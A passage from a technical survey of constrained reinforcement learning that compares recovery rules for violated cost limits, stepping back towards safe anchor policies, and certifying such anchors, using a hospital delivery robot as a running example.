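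These rates apply to the policy that CRPO returns at the end, which it draws at random from the rounds in which every estimated cost was within tolerance. The policies the robot runs during training may still be unsafe. If no policy can meet all the limits, even with the tolerance, and the estimates are accurate, no round would qualify and CRPO would have no policy to return.

### Using all the cost gradients in one update

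Kim and colleagues call the one-at-a-time approach naive and replace it with *gradient integration*. When the trust region contains no feasible step, SDAC looks for the smallest change that would fix every violation at once:

$$\min_\Delta\;\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i^\top\Delta+\tilde c_i\le0\;\text{ for every } i,$$

$$\tilde c_i=\min\Big(\sqrt{2\delta\,b_i^\top H^{-1}b_i},\;\;c_i+\zeta\Big).$$

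The small number $\zeta$ is a safety margin. The first term in the minimum caps the reduction required for each cost at the most that one full step could achieve for that cost alone. Without the cap, a cost with a large gradient could dominate the direction. A limit that the policy already meets stays in the problem with a negative $\tilde c_i$, so its cost may rise only as far as its slack allows. If the solution is too long for the trust region, SDAC shortens it to fit without changing its direction.

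In the two-parameter example, ignoring $\zeta$, the solution is $(-1,-1.5)$, which SDAC shortens to $(-0.55,-0.83)$. This step reduces both violations by a little over half, and the next ordinary update can meet both limits. The naive approach needed three recovery steps to reach the same point.

Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration takes a finite number of updates to reach a policy that meets every limit. They assume that the costs are smooth and convex functions of the parameters, that every parameter direction changes behaviour by at least some minimum amount, and that some policy meets all the limits by a margin of $\zeta$. The trust region must also be small enough, and its maximum size is proportional to $\zeta$.

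The argument depends heavily on the convexity assumption. If the costs are convex and some policy meets every limit, then moving straight towards that policy's parameters lowers every violated cost at once, so the gradients of two violated costs cannot point in exactly opposite directions. The costs of a neural network policy are not convex in its parameters, so two violated costs can have exactly opposite gradients even when a feasible policy exists elsewhere. The problem above then has no solution. Kim and colleagues defend the assumption as common in research on learning several tasks at once, but that does not show that it holds.

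On simulated walking robots, SDAC took 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best methods to meet all the limits. That figure compares whole methods, so gradient integration may not account for all of the difference. SDAC also trains its cost-estimating networks in a new way designed to reduce bias, and better cost estimates could speed up recovery by themselves. Kim and colleagues give more direct evidence for gradient integration, reporting that it restored policies more stably than the one-at-a-time rule.

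GradS (2024), short for gradient shaping, also addresses interacting constraint gradients. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes GradS from methods that resolve conflicts between safety and reward.

### Adding up the squared violations

Another approach is to combine the violations into one number and lower that. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, do this for software that matches buyers with sellers on an exchange, where the costs measure unequal treatment of different groups of traders. Their method takes CPO's ordinary step with an adjustable margin below each limit, and it has a recovery step for when no such step exists. They define

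$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i\max\big(0,\;J_{C_i}(\theta)-d_i\big)^2$$

and prove that a sufficiently short step along $-H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L$ lowers it. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal L$ is a sum of the cost gradients, each weighted by its current violation, so costs within their limits drop out.

The proof guarantees that the total violation falls, but not that every individual violation does. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the two-parameter example with a step of length 1. Negative numbers mean slack.

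| Recovery rule | First cost minus limit | Second cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Lower the first cost only | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Lower the second cost only | 1.80 | −0.90 |
| Gradient integration | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Squared violations | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Plain sum of the cost gradients | 0.68 | −0.22 |

Here, descent on the squared violations is almost the same as descent on the first cost alone, because the first violation is ten times as large as the second. The second cost will get more weight once its violation has grown. The weights also depend on units, so an energy violation counts for far more in joules than in watt-hours.

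The last row of the table shows the step that Cheng and colleagues' algorithm takes as written, which differs from the step their proof covers. The algorithm adds the unweighted gradients of all the costs, including those already within their limits. This rule does well in the table only because the two gradients happen to have the same length. If the designer measures the first cost in units half as large, its gradient becomes $(2,0)$ and the step raises the second cost. This can happen even if the first cost is far below its limit and only the second exceeds its limit.

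Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a recovery step is worth having. Without one, on stock market data, the share of violations rose from 2.5% to 5.5%, and the share of orders filled fell from 91% to 68%. They explain that the margins kept growing when nothing brought the policy back within its limits, which made it overcautious. On cryptocurrency data, violations rose from 3.2% to 11.2%. However, they describe the paper as work in progress, and not all of its numbers are consistent. They claim 2.1 times the reward of the nearest competitor on a simulated ant, but their table gives 45.5 against 30.5, or about 1.5 times.

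### Keeping reward in the update

All these recovery steps ignore reward. SB-TRPO, the method that Kanwar and colleagues propose, has no separate recovery mode. At each update it works out the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows, then requires only a fraction $\beta$ of it:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta,$$

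where $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within the trust region. This problem always has a solution, because the policy with cost $c_k^*$ satisfies it. With $\beta=1$ it becomes CPO with a limit of zero, recovery steps included. Kanwar and colleagues use $\beta=0.75$.

For neural networks, SB-TRPO computes one TRPO step for reward and another for cost, then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to reduce cost by the required amount. A line search then shortens the mixed step until the KL divergence is within its cap and the surrogate cost does not rise. A short enough step in the mixed direction is guaranteed not to reduce reward if the cost step alone would not, but reward may fall if the two steps conflict.

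When the direction that raises reward and the direction that lowers risk are more than 90 degrees apart, Hao and colleagues' method, CCPO, removes from each the part that opposes the other. It then scales the two remainders to equal length and adds them. The sum is less than 90 degrees from both original directions, so a short enough step along it raises reward and lowers risk. If the two original directions are almost exactly opposite, little remains after the removal, and CCPO follows the risk-lowering direction alone.

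The three-parameter example shows how much the rules differ. Its reward gradient is $(3,2,1)$, and only the first cost exceeds its limit, by too much to fix in one step. The cone method's step is scaled to length 1 for comparison.

| Rule | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| SB-TRPO, exact solution | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| SB-TRPO, mixture of two steps | −0.75 | −2.06 |
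| Cone method | −0.31 | +1.18 |

If SB-TRPO solves its problem exactly, giving up a quarter of the cost reduction preserves most of the reward. The mixture preserves much less, but Kanwar and colleagues use it because the exact solution is numerically fragile in large networks. The cone method gains reward even while the policy is unsafe, but it would take about three times as many updates as CPO to remove the same violation.

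In Kanwar and colleagues' experiments, SB-TRPO averaged a reward of 2.4 on the point robot's goal task and 2.1 on the car's, while CPO's rewards were negative on both. But SB-TRPO was less safe on these tasks, with no violation in 68% and 66% of its episodes, compared with 86% and 82% of CPO's. On the car's circle task, SB-TRPO earned 7.5, nearly eight times as much as CPO, and was equally safe, with no violation in 99% of episodes under both methods.

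Neither method resolves conflicts between limits. SB-TRPO takes a single cost and tries to reduce it to zero. If every limit is zero, the costs can safely be added together, because a sum of non-negative costs is zero only when each cost is zero. But when zero cannot be reached, the method minimises the sum and may allow more of one cost, such as collisions, to reduce another, such as time in restricted areas. It cannot directly handle positive limits, such as 200 watt-hours.

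The cone method accepts several constraints but merges them before it computes any gradient. At each state it combines the sizes of all the violations into a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which mostly reflects the worst of them. It then carries this score back from later states $x'$ to earlier ones:

$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,\big(1-s(x)\big)\,\mathbb E\big[F(x')\big].$$

The risk $F$ is zero exactly when the policy never breaks a constraint from a given state onwards. If a change reduces one violation from 2 to 1 and creates a new violation of 1 elsewhere, the score falls, which counts as progress under this method.

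Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, each update made during a conflict raises reward and lowers risk. They also prove that the policy comes within any chosen tolerance of the lowest attainable risk, which may be above zero, in finitely many updates. This second result assumes that the risk gradient stays large wherever the risk is well above its minimum, so the policy can't get stuck at a higher risk.

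The method was tested on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation and the average return near the end of training.

| Task | Cone method: violations | Cone method: return | CPO: violations | CPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 4.9% | 23.7 | 50.2% | 22.4 |
| Car, goal | 0.5% | 28.6 | 46.9% | 12.7 |
| Doggo, goal | 0.3% | 25.1 | 4.8% | 25.7 |
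| Racecar, goal | 4.5% | 13.9 | 26.1% | 17.7 |

The cone method had far fewer violations on every task, but somewhat lower return on the last two. It keeps lowering risk throughout training, while CPO is not designed to lower a cost that is already within its limit. Counting episodes with any violation therefore favours the cone method whenever CPO's limit is above zero.

### How much recovery achieves alone

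If CPO spends much of its training in recovery, the constrained step at the centre of the method may matter less than it seems. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, tested this with a baseline called BACKTRACK. When the latest policy is within its limit, BACKTRACK maximises reward in the trust region and ignores the cost. When the policy is over its limit, it minimises the cost and ignores reward. This is CRPO's rule for a single cost. (The name refers to going back to safety after a violation, not to the backtracking line search.)

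Sikchi and colleagues ran BACKTRACK, CPO and other methods on 12 Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds, and measured the share of policies during training that exceeded the limit. Averaged over the tasks, this share was nearly 100% for PPO, which ignores costs, 46% for BACKTRACK and 37% for CPO. BACKTRACK, which uses only the recovery rule, therefore achieved most of CPO's reduction relative to PPO. The researchers call BACKTRACK competitive and conclude that recovery is enough to explain CPO's performance.

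The results don't fully support that conclusion. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies than CPO on nine of the 12 tasks and fewer on only one. On the car's harder goal task, 84% of BACKTRACK's policies were unsafe, compared with 57% of CPO's. On its harder pushing task, the figures were 79% and 49%. BACKTRACK also earned about twice as much reward on average, 31% of PPO's compared with 14% for CPO. The constrained step therefore seems to make a real difference by giving up reward for fewer violations.

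The averages also include four tasks with the Doggo robot, on which neither method learned much. CPO was never over the limit there but earned at most 1.4% of PPO's reward. Without those tasks, BACKTRACK's share of unsafe policies rises to 68% and CPO's to 55%. A policy just over the limit counts the same as one far beyond it, and the test had only one cost. With several conflicting limits, recovery would be harder and a step that avoids violations in the first place could help more, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

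Kanwar and colleagues cite the angle between each update and the reward gradient as evidence that CPO relies on recovery when the limit is zero. On the car's circle task, most of CPO's updates were at 90 degrees or more to the gradient, while most of SB-TRPO's were between 60 and 70 degrees.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If every step length fails in a line search, that does not show that the limits are impossible to meet together. The cause could also be a poor search direction, a noisy batch or a curved constraint boundary. Failed recovery steps don't show it either, because they only cover policies within the trust region.

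The hospital robot cannot meet both limits once the energy limit is cut to 190 watt-hours. If it takes the short route in a share $p$ of its runs, it uses $210-60p$ watt-hours and spends $20p$ seconds in restricted areas. The energy plus three times the seconds is therefore 210 for every $p$, but meeting the energy limit and the 5-second limit would require a sum of at most $190+3\times5=205$. This argument relies on both costs being linear in $p$. For a neural network, a similar weighted sum may have a local minimum near the current parameters and still be much lower elsewhere.

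The recovery rules fail in different ways under these two limits. CRPO keeps switching between saving energy and avoiding the ward, unless its tolerance is wide enough to cover the gap. Gradient integration has no solution when both limits are violated, because the two gradients are exactly opposed. Descent on the squared violations settles at a share of 32.5%, with 190.5 watt-hours and 6.5 restricted seconds. This compromise depends on the choice of units. With energy in joules, the same rule would meet the energy limit almost exactly and leave nearly all of the violation in the restricted areas. Canary's recovery rule, which restores the limit on the mean first, at least makes its priority explicit.

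A designer can test whether any policy can meet every limit by training on the costs alone. Finding such a policy shows that the limits are compatible, but training can fail even when one exists. On the point robot's harder goal task, Sikchi and colleagues found no safe policy even when they trained only on the cost, and they blamed the environment for every method's poor safety there. But they also reported that a quarter of the policies CPO produced during training on that task were within the limit, as were two-thirds of those from their own method.

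## Stepping back toward a policy known to be safe

Once a designer has a policy that meets every limit, the learning algorithm can use it as a *safe anchor*: steps start from it, or the algorithm shortens them towards it. The phrase has no fixed meaning in the literature, where researchers also write of baselines, backups, priors and reference policies. Three kinds of policy fill the role:

- **The last accepted policy.** CPO's line search shortens every step towards the current parameters. This anchor moves with each update, and it is only as safe as the latest check was accurate.
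- **A fixed backup controller.** This is usually a simple rule that engineers can analyse mathematically. It stays the same throughout training.
- **A cautious prior policy.** A designer trains it beforehand, in a simulator or on old data, to keep costs low even if the simulator or the data are somewhat wrong.

"Safe" can also mean earning enough reward. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) run a new policy only if a pessimistic estimate shows that cumulative reward will stay above a set fraction of what a baseline policy would have earned, and otherwise run the baseline. This protects against poor performance, but the baseline could still break every cost limit.

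### Why the anchor needs slack

Let $s$ be the step from the known safe policy ($s=0$) towards a candidate policy ($s=1$), and suppose that every expected cost changes continuously with $s$. If the safe policy's cost is strictly below a limit, the cost stays below that limit for some distance along the path. If this is true for every limit and the number of limits is finite, the shortest of these distances is positive, so some positive step meets every limit, however unsafe the candidate is.

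That step may be tiny. If cost $i$ rises by at most $L_i$ per unit of $s$, every step up to the smallest ratio of slack to $L_i$ across the costs is safe. With a slack of 4 and an $L_i$ of 4,000, this guarantees safety only up to a step of 0.001. A line search that multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failed try reaches that length on its 32nd try. By default, FSRL and OmniSafe stop well before that, so both could miss a safe step that exists.

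If the anchor is exactly on a limit, there may be no safe step larger than zero. The hospital robot's best mix of routes is such an anchor, because any increase in short-route runs breaks the limit on restricted seconds.

### How far the slack reaches

If the costs are linear along the path, there is a simple formula for the longest safe step. Let $a_i$ be the anchor's cost, $c_i$ the candidate's and $d_i$ the limit. At step $s$ the cost is $a_i + s(c_i - a_i)$, and it stays at or under $d_i$ as long as

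$$s\;\le\;\frac{d_i-a_i}{c_i-a_i}\;=\;\frac{\text{slack}_i}{\text{slack}_i+\text{excess}_i},$$

where the slack is $d_i-a_i$ and the excess is $c_i-d_i$, the amount by which the candidate breaks the limit. Limits that the candidate meets impose no restriction, because the cost is within them at both ends of the line. The longest safe step is therefore the smallest of these fractions over the limits that the candidate breaks, or 1 if it breaks none.

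Suppose a designer limits near misses, energy and restricted seconds to 10, 25 and 5.

| | Near misses | Energy | Restricted seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Anchor's cost | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Candidate's cost | 16 | 24 | 13 |
| Slack | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Excess | 6 | none | 8 |
| Longest step this limit allows | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cost at a step of 1/3 | 8 | 21.3 | 5 |

The third limit, on restricted seconds, sets the step at 1/3. A line search with a factor of 0.8 would accept 0.328 on its sixth try, so the formula mainly saves tries. But the formula needs cost estimates for the full candidate, which is further from the data than the policy the robot will run.

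The formula is also safe for convex costs, because a convex curve never rises above the straight line between its ends. If restricted seconds followed $1+12s^2$ instead, they would be only 2.3 at a step of 1/3, and the limit on near misses would make 1/2 the longest safe step. For other paths, including many through a neural network's parameters, the formula can fail because a policy partway along may have a higher cost than the policy at either end.

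When the step is short, errors in estimating the anchor's costs matter more than errors in estimating the candidate's. At a step of 1/3, the anchor's cost has a weight of 2/3. If the anchor actually averages 2 restricted seconds instead of 1, the new policy averages 5.7 and breaks the limit. The anchor is also the policy that a designer can safely run many times to get an accurate estimate.

At the hospital robot's fork, the formula finds the best mix directly. Suppose the anchor takes the short route in 20% of runs and averages 4 restricted seconds, while the candidate always takes it and averages 20. The anchor's slack is 1 second and the candidate's excess is 15, so the step is 1/16, which raises the share of short-route runs to 25%. If this new policy becomes the next anchor, it has no slack on restricted seconds. Keeping the 20% policy as the anchor preserves the 1 second of slack for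 every later candidate, but moving candidates back towards it can undo reward gained in earlier updates.

### Mixing in a little of a new policy

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used the current policy as an anchor long before CPO, but only to protect reward. They call their method *conservative policy iteration*. It takes a candidate $\pi'$ that usually chooses better actions than the current policy $\pi$, and mixes the two at every state:

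$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a|s).$$

At each step, the new policy follows the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Kakade and Langford prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Here $\mathbb A$ is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any one state. The first term is the gain if the robot keeps visiting the same states. The second is a worst-case penalty for changes in the states visited, like the one in CPO's bound. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain, so a short enough step improves the policy whenever $\mathbb A$ is positive. *Safe Policy Iteration* justifies small updates on the grounds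 that similar policies visit similar states, which is also why CPO uses a trust region.

The provably safe policy updates are small. Kakade and Langford scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and $R$ and set $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb A/(4R)$, which guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb A^2/(8R)$. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\mathbb A=0.1$, the new policy follows the candidate about once in 4,000 time steps and gains at least 0.00125. The method stops when the estimated advantage falls below two-thirds of a chosen tolerance, and a tolerance of 0.1 could require up to 7,200 candidates.

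With its signs reversed, the same inequality bounds how far each cost can rise, so a designer can choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps every bound within its slack. Suppose a cost has a slack of 4, the candidate's average cost advantage is 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The largest permitted $\alpha$ is then about 0.026, compared with 0.4 if the penalty term is left out.

These results apply to mixtures of action probabilities. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks gives a different policy, to which the inequality doesn't apply. A true mixture requires storing every candidate that still has some weight, so after 1,000 updates the robot might need 1,000 networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative policy iteration yet guarantees improvement at every step when value functions are approximated.

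### A neural network that starts as a safe controller

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, combine a fixed backup controller with the last accepted parameters. Their method, SCPO, adds a neural network's output to the action that the controller chooses:

$$\pi_\theta(x)=\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)+\phi_\theta(x).$$

The last layers of the network $\phi_\theta$ start with zero weights, so the network initially outputs zero and the combined policy is identical to the controller. Training then moves away from this safe starting point. Very close to the target state, the policy uses the controller alone.

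The controller comes with a proof of stability. Within a certified region of states, it must use only permitted actions, keep the system inside the region and lower a *Lyapunov function* at every step until the system reaches its target. Like stored energy, this function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. SCPO requires the combined policy to meet the same conditions, but lets the function fall more slowly, by up to a chosen fraction. The controller therefore lowers the function faster than SCPO requires. Unlike CPO's limits on average cost, these conditions apply to every state along a trajectory.

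The program can measure whether a set of parameters meets the safety conditions by running the policy from chosen starting states. It doesn't need to know how each condition depends on the parameters. Let $g_j(\theta)$ be the measured value of condition $j$, which is negative when there is slack. One update then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute an ordinary gradient step that improves the task objective, ignoring safety.
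2. Run the policy that this step would produce and record its safety values. Add the step to a bank of recent updates whose safety values are also on record.
3. Among combinations of the updates in the bank, find the one closest to the ordinary step that satisfies a cautious estimate of every condition.
4. Shorten this combination by a backtracking line search until the objective improves enough.
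5. Run the resulting policy and measure every condition again. If it breaks one, make the estimates more cautious and return to the third operation. Otherwise accept it.

The cautious estimate makes the third operation a convex problem. Let the bank contain updates $\Delta^{(1)},\dots,\Delta^{(m)}$ with measured values $g_j^{(1)},\dots,g_j^{(m)}$, and let the new update be $\Delta=\sum_i\xi_i\Delta^{(i)}$. SCPO requires, for every $j$,

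$$g_j(\theta)+\sum_i\xi_i\big(g_j^{(i)}-g_j(\theta)\big)+\frac{\ell_j}{2}\Big(\|\Delta\|^2+\sum_i|\xi_i|\,\|\Delta^{(i)}\|^2\Big)\le0.$$

The first two terms extrapolate linearly from the measured values. The last term is a margin for curvature, and its size depends on a constant $\ell_j$ that the program has to estimate. The only unknowns are the $m$ weights $\xi_i$, so the problem doesn't grow with the size of the network.

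If the bank contains only the ordinary step and the curvature margin is zero, the condition reduces to the slack formula. In the three-limit example, restricted seconds have a slack of 4 and an excess of 8, so the step is 1/3. With an update of length 1 and $\ell_j=6$ for each limit, the step falls to about 0.25. With more updates in the bank, SCPO can also change direction, as CPO's multipliers do.

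The set of permitted weights is convex, and it contains zero because making no change keeps the current policy safe. So if an update meets the estimates, every shorter version of it does too. Cao and colleagues state this as a lemma. Their line search therefore has to test only the objective, which makes it simpler than CPO's. They also prove that any nonzero projected update points in a direction that improves the objective. The search requires a fixed share of the predicted improvement, which is a stricter test than OmniSafe and FSRL apply to reward.

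The lemma guarantees the true safety conditions only if each $\ell_j$ is large enough, so SCPO measures the conditions again before accepting a step. Using fresh runs of the new policy avoids a weakness of CPO's check, which reuses the batch that produced the step. However, SCPO also runs the policy produced by the unrestricted gradient step to check whether it is unsafe. It may therefore test unsafe policies even if every policy it accepts is safe, so a designer would have to do this testing in a simulator.

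A policy exactly on a limit can still get stuck. With no slack, SCPO can use only combinations of recent updates whose measured reduction in the limited cost outweighs the curvature margin. Cao and colleagues consider a related problem the method's main limitation. It can be overcautious because the projection only recombines recent updates and creates no new directions for improvement.

Cao and colleagues tested SCPO on two small problems. The first was to fit the curve $\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 7x$ for $x$ between −3 and 3 while keeping the output between −1.4 and 1.4. The safe starting policy always output zero, and the program checked the limit at 64 evenly spaced points. SCPO fitted the curve where it lay within the limit and levelled off at the limit elsewhere, with no violation. Training with a penalty of weight 1 instead of the projection did break the limit, even though this method could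 use the limit's gradient, which SCPO cannot. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair, and testing one penalty weight gives little evidence of how well a better choice would do.

The second problem was to control an object's position and velocity with a force between −1 and 1. The network had to imitate an expert designed to be harmful, which pushed too hard and added erratic disturbances. The safe controller came from a standard method for linear systems. SCPO moved the policy towards the expert's behaviour but preserved the region of states from which the controller could safely reach the target. The expert failed from a substantial part of that region. This shows that the projection can preserve safety when the policy imitates a harmful expert, but the system had only two state variables and known, deterministic motion.

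SCPO relies on a set of safety-critical scenarios, which someone has to choose, for both its estimates and its final check. Cao and colleagues describe this set as a practical substitute for testing every case and leave its design to future work. The step-by-step guarantee therefore covers only the situations the set represents. If no scenario has a wheelchair behind a door, SCPO can accept hundreds of updates that each make the robot more dangerous in that situation. Using the same scenarios for every update adds to the risk, because training can exploit any gap in their coverage.

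### Falling back in the middle of an episode

An algorithm can also switch to a safe policy while the robot is running, instead of looking for a safe policy between two others. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with a cautious prior policy. Their method, SOOPER, learns a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

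$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior. It includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. The robot takes the proposed action if the sum is below the limit $d$, and otherwise follows the prior.

Suppose the hospital robot has already spent 2 seconds in restricted areas, against a limit of 5. If it entered the next ward, the prior would need an estimated 2.5 more seconds at most to bring it out. Without discounting, the total is at most 4.5 seconds, so the robot may enter. If the estimate were 4 seconds, the robot would have to follow the prior from the door.

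SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the robot would switch to the prior policy. The new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely do better. As the model improves, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks and the robot needs the prior less often.

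Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot runs during training meets the limit on expected cost. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty and that, from every state, the prior's expected cost is no higher than that of the best feasible policy. The second assumption is demanding because a prior that drives carefully in corridors but was never trained in a ward could satisfy the limit from its usual starting point and still have a higher expected cost than the best feasible policy when starting in a ward.

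SOOPER was the only method tested that met its limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks, where the dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. CRPO and a primal-dual method started from the same priors but lacked SOOPER's protection. Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its cost limit and ended with about twice the prior's reward.

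The method tracks one cost. A natural way to extend it to several limits is to calculate one sum per cost and switch if any sum reaches its limit, but a single prior would then have to keep every cost low. Switching to the hospital's long route, for example, would meet the limit on restricted seconds but break the one on energy.

A sudden switch between policies also makes behaviour jump, which can disrupt learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) present AutoSafe, which moves gradually from performance-driven to safety-preserving behaviour as risk rises. They report strong safety in simulated control tasks and also tested AutoSafe on a physical cart that balances a pole.

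### How to certify an anchor

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no one can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. Even a robot that stands still is safe only if nothing runs into it. Certificates differ in the assumptions they require.

The proof for SCPO's controller holds for one model of the system and one region of states. Vignola and colleagues allow for an imperfect model. They assume a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by a positive margin under every model within that bound. This margin is the slack that an anchor needs. Checking every possible model is impractical, so their method draws a finite number of them and enforces the limit on each. A formal guarantee can require many models, but they report that far fewer are enough in practice.

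Testing requires no model but takes many runs. Suppose each run of the hospital robot has either one collision or none. If the true rate were 0.05 or higher, 59 runs without a collision would occur less than 5% of the time, so that result is fairly good evidence that the policy meets its limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.04, to leave some slack, takes 74 such runs. With limits on three costs, each test also needs a stricter threshold, as in the line search.

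However, requiring no collisions is a strict test. The anchor that takes the short route in 20% of runs meets the limit, with 0.032 collisions per run, but it would complete 59 runs without a collision only about 15% of the time. A designer can allow for a few collisions by running a longer test. This is practical for a fixed anchor because it is tested only once, and the test runs are not used to choose the policy. When the anchor is the last accepted policy, every update needs a new test.

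*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to determine how far an untested policy may depart from it at a risk level the user declares. The guarantee holds for finite amounts of data and doesn't require the loss to rise steadily as the new policy gets more freedom. It therefore needs weaker assumptions about the path than the slack formula does, but it still depends on having a safe reference policy.

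### When the anchor stops being safe

A safety certificate may not hold if conditions change after it is obtained. Suppose a ward closes and the detour adds 2 restricted seconds to every policy in the three-limit example. The anchor now averages 3 seconds and the candidate 15, so the slack has halved to 2 and the longest safe step has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6. An algorithm that still uses the old figures will take a step of 1/3 and accept a policy that averages 7 seconds, against a limit of 5. If the detour instead adds 5 seconds, the anchor itself breaks the limit, so even shortening the step to zero doesn't help.

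The obvious precaution is to keep measuring the anchor, but this may be slow to detect the change. If the robot uses its anchor in one run out of ten, a batch of 200 runs includes only 20 anchor runs. If the anchor's collision rate rose from 0.032 to 0.1, the expected number of collisions in those 20 runs would rise from 0.6 to 2, so many batches would still look normal.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) deals with changing conditions by tracking how often a robot's predictions are wrong. Its guarantee requires the policy to be "eventually safe", meaning that after enough errors it can return to behaviour whose error rate is below the target. For example, a walking robot might slow down on unfamiliar ground until it can predict its footing again. The fallback no longer has to be one fixed policy, but some behaviour with a low enough error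 rate must still exist under the new conditions.

A learner can also learn from an old policy without assuming it is safe. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called SPACE. The old policy, or baseline, may come from an earlier task, a teacher or recorded human behaviour. The project's web page, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, compares possible baselines to two driving instructors, one a former racing driver and the other a former school bus driver. A learner can pick up useful skills from both but still has to obey its own limits.

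Each SPACE update begins with a TRPO step towards higher reward. It then moves the result to the nearest policy within a certain divergence of the baseline, and from there to the nearest policy estimated to meet the cost limit. The cost correction comes last, so safety takes priority over staying near the baseline. The permitted divergence starts small, and SPACE increases it whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous update. The increase is proportional to the squared difference between the current cost and its limit. An unsafe baseline therefore guides early training but can't keep the policy above the cost limit indefinitely.

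Yang and colleagues' formula for the combined update calculates the cost correction as if the move towards the baseline had not happened. If that move raises the cost, the correction is too small.

They tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and a racing game with a baseline trained on human play. On the Gather and Circle tasks from the first CPO experiments, SPACE met its limit whether the baseline had almost no cost or broke the limit. An unsafe baseline with high reward helped the policy gain reward faster at first, while a safe one helped more later. On Circle, letting the permitted divergence grow gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

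Across all the tasks, Yang and colleagues report 40% more reward than competing methods and a tenth as many violations. Some of those competitors were versions of CPO that also rewarded closeness to the baseline. The weight on this extra reward was meant to shrink during training, but they set it to 1, and the rule they describe for updating it raises it to a power each time, which leaves it at 1. These competitors may therefore have followed poor baselines for longer than intended.

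SPACE does not guarantee that the region around the baseline will grow large enough to include the best policy. Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges, but only for a simplified problem in which both the feasible set and that region are convex.

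## When the path between two safe policies is safe

Shortening a step to bring the policy closer to a safe anchor only helps if policies nearer the anchor have lower costs. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm blends the two policies, even when every cost is known exactly.

Suppose the hospital robot stands at the door of a ward (state 1). Action A takes it inside, and action B turns it away and ends the episode. Inside the ward (state 2), action A waits for people to pass and has a cost of 0, while action B pushes past them and has a cost of 1. Both actions end the episode. The limit on the expected cost is 0.1.

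The anchor always plays B. It never enters the ward, so its expected cost is 0. It would push past people if it were ever inside. The candidate always enters and then pushes past people 20% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.2, twice the limit.

### Occupancy measures

An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy takes each action in each state. With discounting, it is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

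which equals the state frequency $d^\pi(s)$ from the CPO surrogate multiplied by $\pi(a|s)$. If $C_i(s,a)$ is the average cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,C_i(s,a).$$

Each expected cost is therefore a weighted sum of the occupancies with weights that don't depend on the policy, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. The cost isn't linear in the action probabilities, because changing them also changes how often the robot visits each state.

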